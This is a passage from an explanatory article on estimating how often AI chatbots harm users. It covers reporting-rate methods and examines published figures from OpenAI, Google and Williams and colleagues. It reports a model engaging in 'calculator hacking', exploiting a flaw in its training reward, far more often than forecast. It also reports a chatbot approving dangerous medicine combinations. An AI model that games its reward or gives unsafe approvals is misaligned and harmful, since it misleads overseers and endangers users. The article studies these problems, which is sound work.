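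In the simplest version, the reporting rate is the number of reports after the first divided by the total time in which people could have made them. Suppose a city follows a group of fallen branches for a combined 1,000 days after their first reports and receives 50 more. The rate is 0.05 reports a day, so the first report of a new branch would take 20 days on average. If nobody clears the branch for 30 days, there is about a 22% chance that nobody reports it in that time.

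The counting period needs to be chosen carefully. Liu and colleagues start counting after the first report of a problem and stop when the city inspects it or starts work, or after a fixed period. If they stopped just before the second report, they would always count zero. They also remove repeat reports from the same caller, who might just be impatient.

Applied to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York, the method gave an estimated average wait of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens before someone first reported a hazardous tree in poor condition. For a problem with roots, sewers or sidewalks, the estimated wait was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting rates for similar problems differed by up to about threefold between small districts.

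The method needs several people who can see the same problem and decide independently whether to report it, but a private chat usually has only one witness. A second report from her shows persistence, not how likely another user would be to complain. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in an apartment or food poisoning, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other.

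Reports could be used to estimate the number of unreported cases when many people see the same AI output and decide independently whether to report it. Examples are a chatbot's public reply on a social network or an image in a shared feed. This might also work for a chatbot in a team's common workspace, if colleagues don't prompt each other to complain. When a post goes viral, reports are no longer independent, because thousands of people may report the output after reading that others have. The estimated reporting rate would then be too high, and the estimated number of unreported cases too low.

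Liu and colleagues also suggest applying the method to software bugs, which many users can encounter separately. A chatbot company could use it to estimate how many distinct faults nobody has reported yet, but not how many conversations each fault affected, since one fault could appear in ten conversations or ten million.

### When there is no random sample

An analyst who has only reports can still state a lower bound on the number of harmful conversations. In the running example, reviewers confirmed harm in 400 conversations with thumbs-downs and 300 with tickets. Because 30 conversations are on both lists, the total is at least 670, provided the checks were sound.

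To go further, the analyst has to assume a reporting rate and state it. If between 1% and 10% of harmful conversations led to a confirmed report through either channel, there were between 6,700 and 67,000 harmful conversations. This range depends on the analyst's judgment about the two rates, so it is not a confidence interval. Readers who think the rate was only 0.5% can recalculate the total as 134,000. The company's records can sometimes provide an upper bound. If the faulty version handled only 50,000 conversations, the top of the range falls from 67,000 to 50,000.

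A wide range can be enough to make a decision. If the company would withdraw an update that caused more than 5,000 harmful conversations, every estimate from 6,700 to 67,000 supports withdrawing it. To justify keeping the update, someone would have to argue that more than 13% of harmful conversations had led to a confirmed report, which would be hard to defend for a harm that users seldom notice.

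A random survey inside the product can help where the company can't read conversations. The survey should ask about a specific experience and appear after randomly chosen conversations, not only those that seem to have gone badly. The company should also publish how many people didn't answer, because their experiences could change the result.

Outsiders seldom have even these options, because labs usually can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. They can use public collections of chats, such as WildChat. Williams and colleagues had a new model answer prompts from WildChat and got forecasts that were informative about misbehavior in ChatGPT, but weaker than those from OpenAI's own traffic. People who contribute their chats to a public collection may differ from other users, especially in what they are willing to confide.

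### Judging a published figure

A company that says a problem affected "a small number of users" could mean 50 people or, on a service with hundreds of millions of users, 400,000. To judge the scale, a reader needs to know what the company counted, out of what total, over what period and by what method, how uncertain the result is, and whether anyone outside the company checked it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives unusually specific figures about users in distress, as shares of both users and messages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies the user shares to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, which gives the approximate numbers below.

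| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Number out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added because some people show more than one sign. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally.

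Most importantly, the numerator is a count of users, not of harmful replies. A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal plans may get a good answer, and may have been in distress before opening the app. Estimating how often the chatbot made things worse would require the share of these conversations that contained a bad reply. OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not report the original rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

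OpenAI also reported that the new model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Multiplying 0.15% of users by the 9% that failed would be wrong because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If about 0.15% of a stable user base shows signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. The weekly figure alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

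OpenAI said its figures might change materially and explained that a detector for something very rare may flag more false cases than true ones. For example, if a condition affects one person in 10,000, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity produces about ten false alarms for every real case it finds. OpenAI did not publish its own detector's error rates or an uncertainty interval, so nobody else can tell how much such errors affect the 0.07% figure. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether replies were acceptable, not whether users were in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped with the project, but the tasks OpenAI lists for them don't include checking its prevalence estimates.

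Google's August 2025 statement about Gemini is much harder to use. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that since June, people had been posting screenshots in which Gemini failed at a task and produced insults about itself. In one, it repeated "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times. On August 7, Google's Logan Kilpatrick called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". The next day, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that the company had already released updates that helped, according to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*.

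The numerator of the spokesperson's figure could be every reply that got stuck in a loop, or only those in which Gemini insulted itself. "Traffic" could mean conversations, replies or the volume of text, and may or may not include other companies' software that uses Gemini. If it meant volume, a few very long loops could raise the percentage substantially. The remark, as quoted, gave no period, so the figure could describe the weeks before the updates or the day after them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the users' reports to between June and early August, and a bug that affected 3% of traffic in June could have affected less than 1% by early August.

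"Less than 1 percent" is also only an upper limit. Out of 10 million conversations, it is consistent with ten affected ones, with 90,000, and with the 20,000 in the running example. Google's earlier figure of one violation in 7 million unique queries at least had a defined denominator. The statement about Gemini could be true, and may have reassured people that most users would never see the bug, but nobody can derive a useful estimate of scale from it.

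OpenAI has since published figures that are closer to what an analyst needs. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They measured 20 kinds of misbehavior, giving the classifier the same instructions before and after a release.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Google, August 2025 | Williams and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Users and messages with possible signs of distress | Unclear | Replies that a classifier labeled as misbehavior |
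| Denominator | Weekly users; all messages | "Gemini traffic" | 100,000 turns of eligible traffic |
| Period | One week, with no dates | None given | Four releases over about eight months |
| Method | Automated detection, with few details | None given | Uniform sampling and fixed instructions |
| Uncertainty | A warning, but no interval | An upper limit only | Measured errors in forecasts; a warning about the classifier |
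| Outside check of the figure | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The study's worst forecast shows why it is useful to measure again after release. To predict how a new model would behave, the researchers had it write the next reply in real conversations with an older model. They looked for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating in which the model exploits a flaw in its training reward. They predicted it would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but in real use of GPT-5.4 they found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real conditions, such as how the model's tools behaved.

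These rates are per turn, so they understate the share of conversations that contain the behavior. If conversations averaged ten turns and the cheating never happened twice in the same one, 35.2 per 100,000 turns would be about 0.35% of conversations. A more recent figure is also per reply. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's statement that newer models follow its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At 99%, if failures were independent, a 100-reply conversation would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Because the conversations were simulated, the figure also doesn't measure how common failures are among users.

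The numerator can also count the wrong thing. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, found that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours without a break, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Long sessions may be a warning sign, but some are spent on homework, and a teenager can get terrible advice in a five-minute chat.

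On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that alerts to parents often came late or never when its test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that many of the tests may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, but Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. The tests used little more than a dozen accounts, too few to show how often alerts fail, but they checked whether alerts arrived, which OpenAI's figures on time spent don't measure. The best check would be for OpenAI to let an outside auditor draw a random sample of conversations that should have triggered an alert and count how many did.

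In the running example, the company could meet all six tests in a few sentences. It would say that its chatbot had approved dangerous combinations of medicines in an estimated 16,000 to 24,000 of 10 million conversations between two stated dates. It would say that staff had read 50,000 conversations chosen at random from all its traffic, and that an outside auditor had rechecked the 100 they judged harmful and several thousand of the others. It would also say that it didn't yet know how many people were affected, and give a date by which it expected to have sampled users too.
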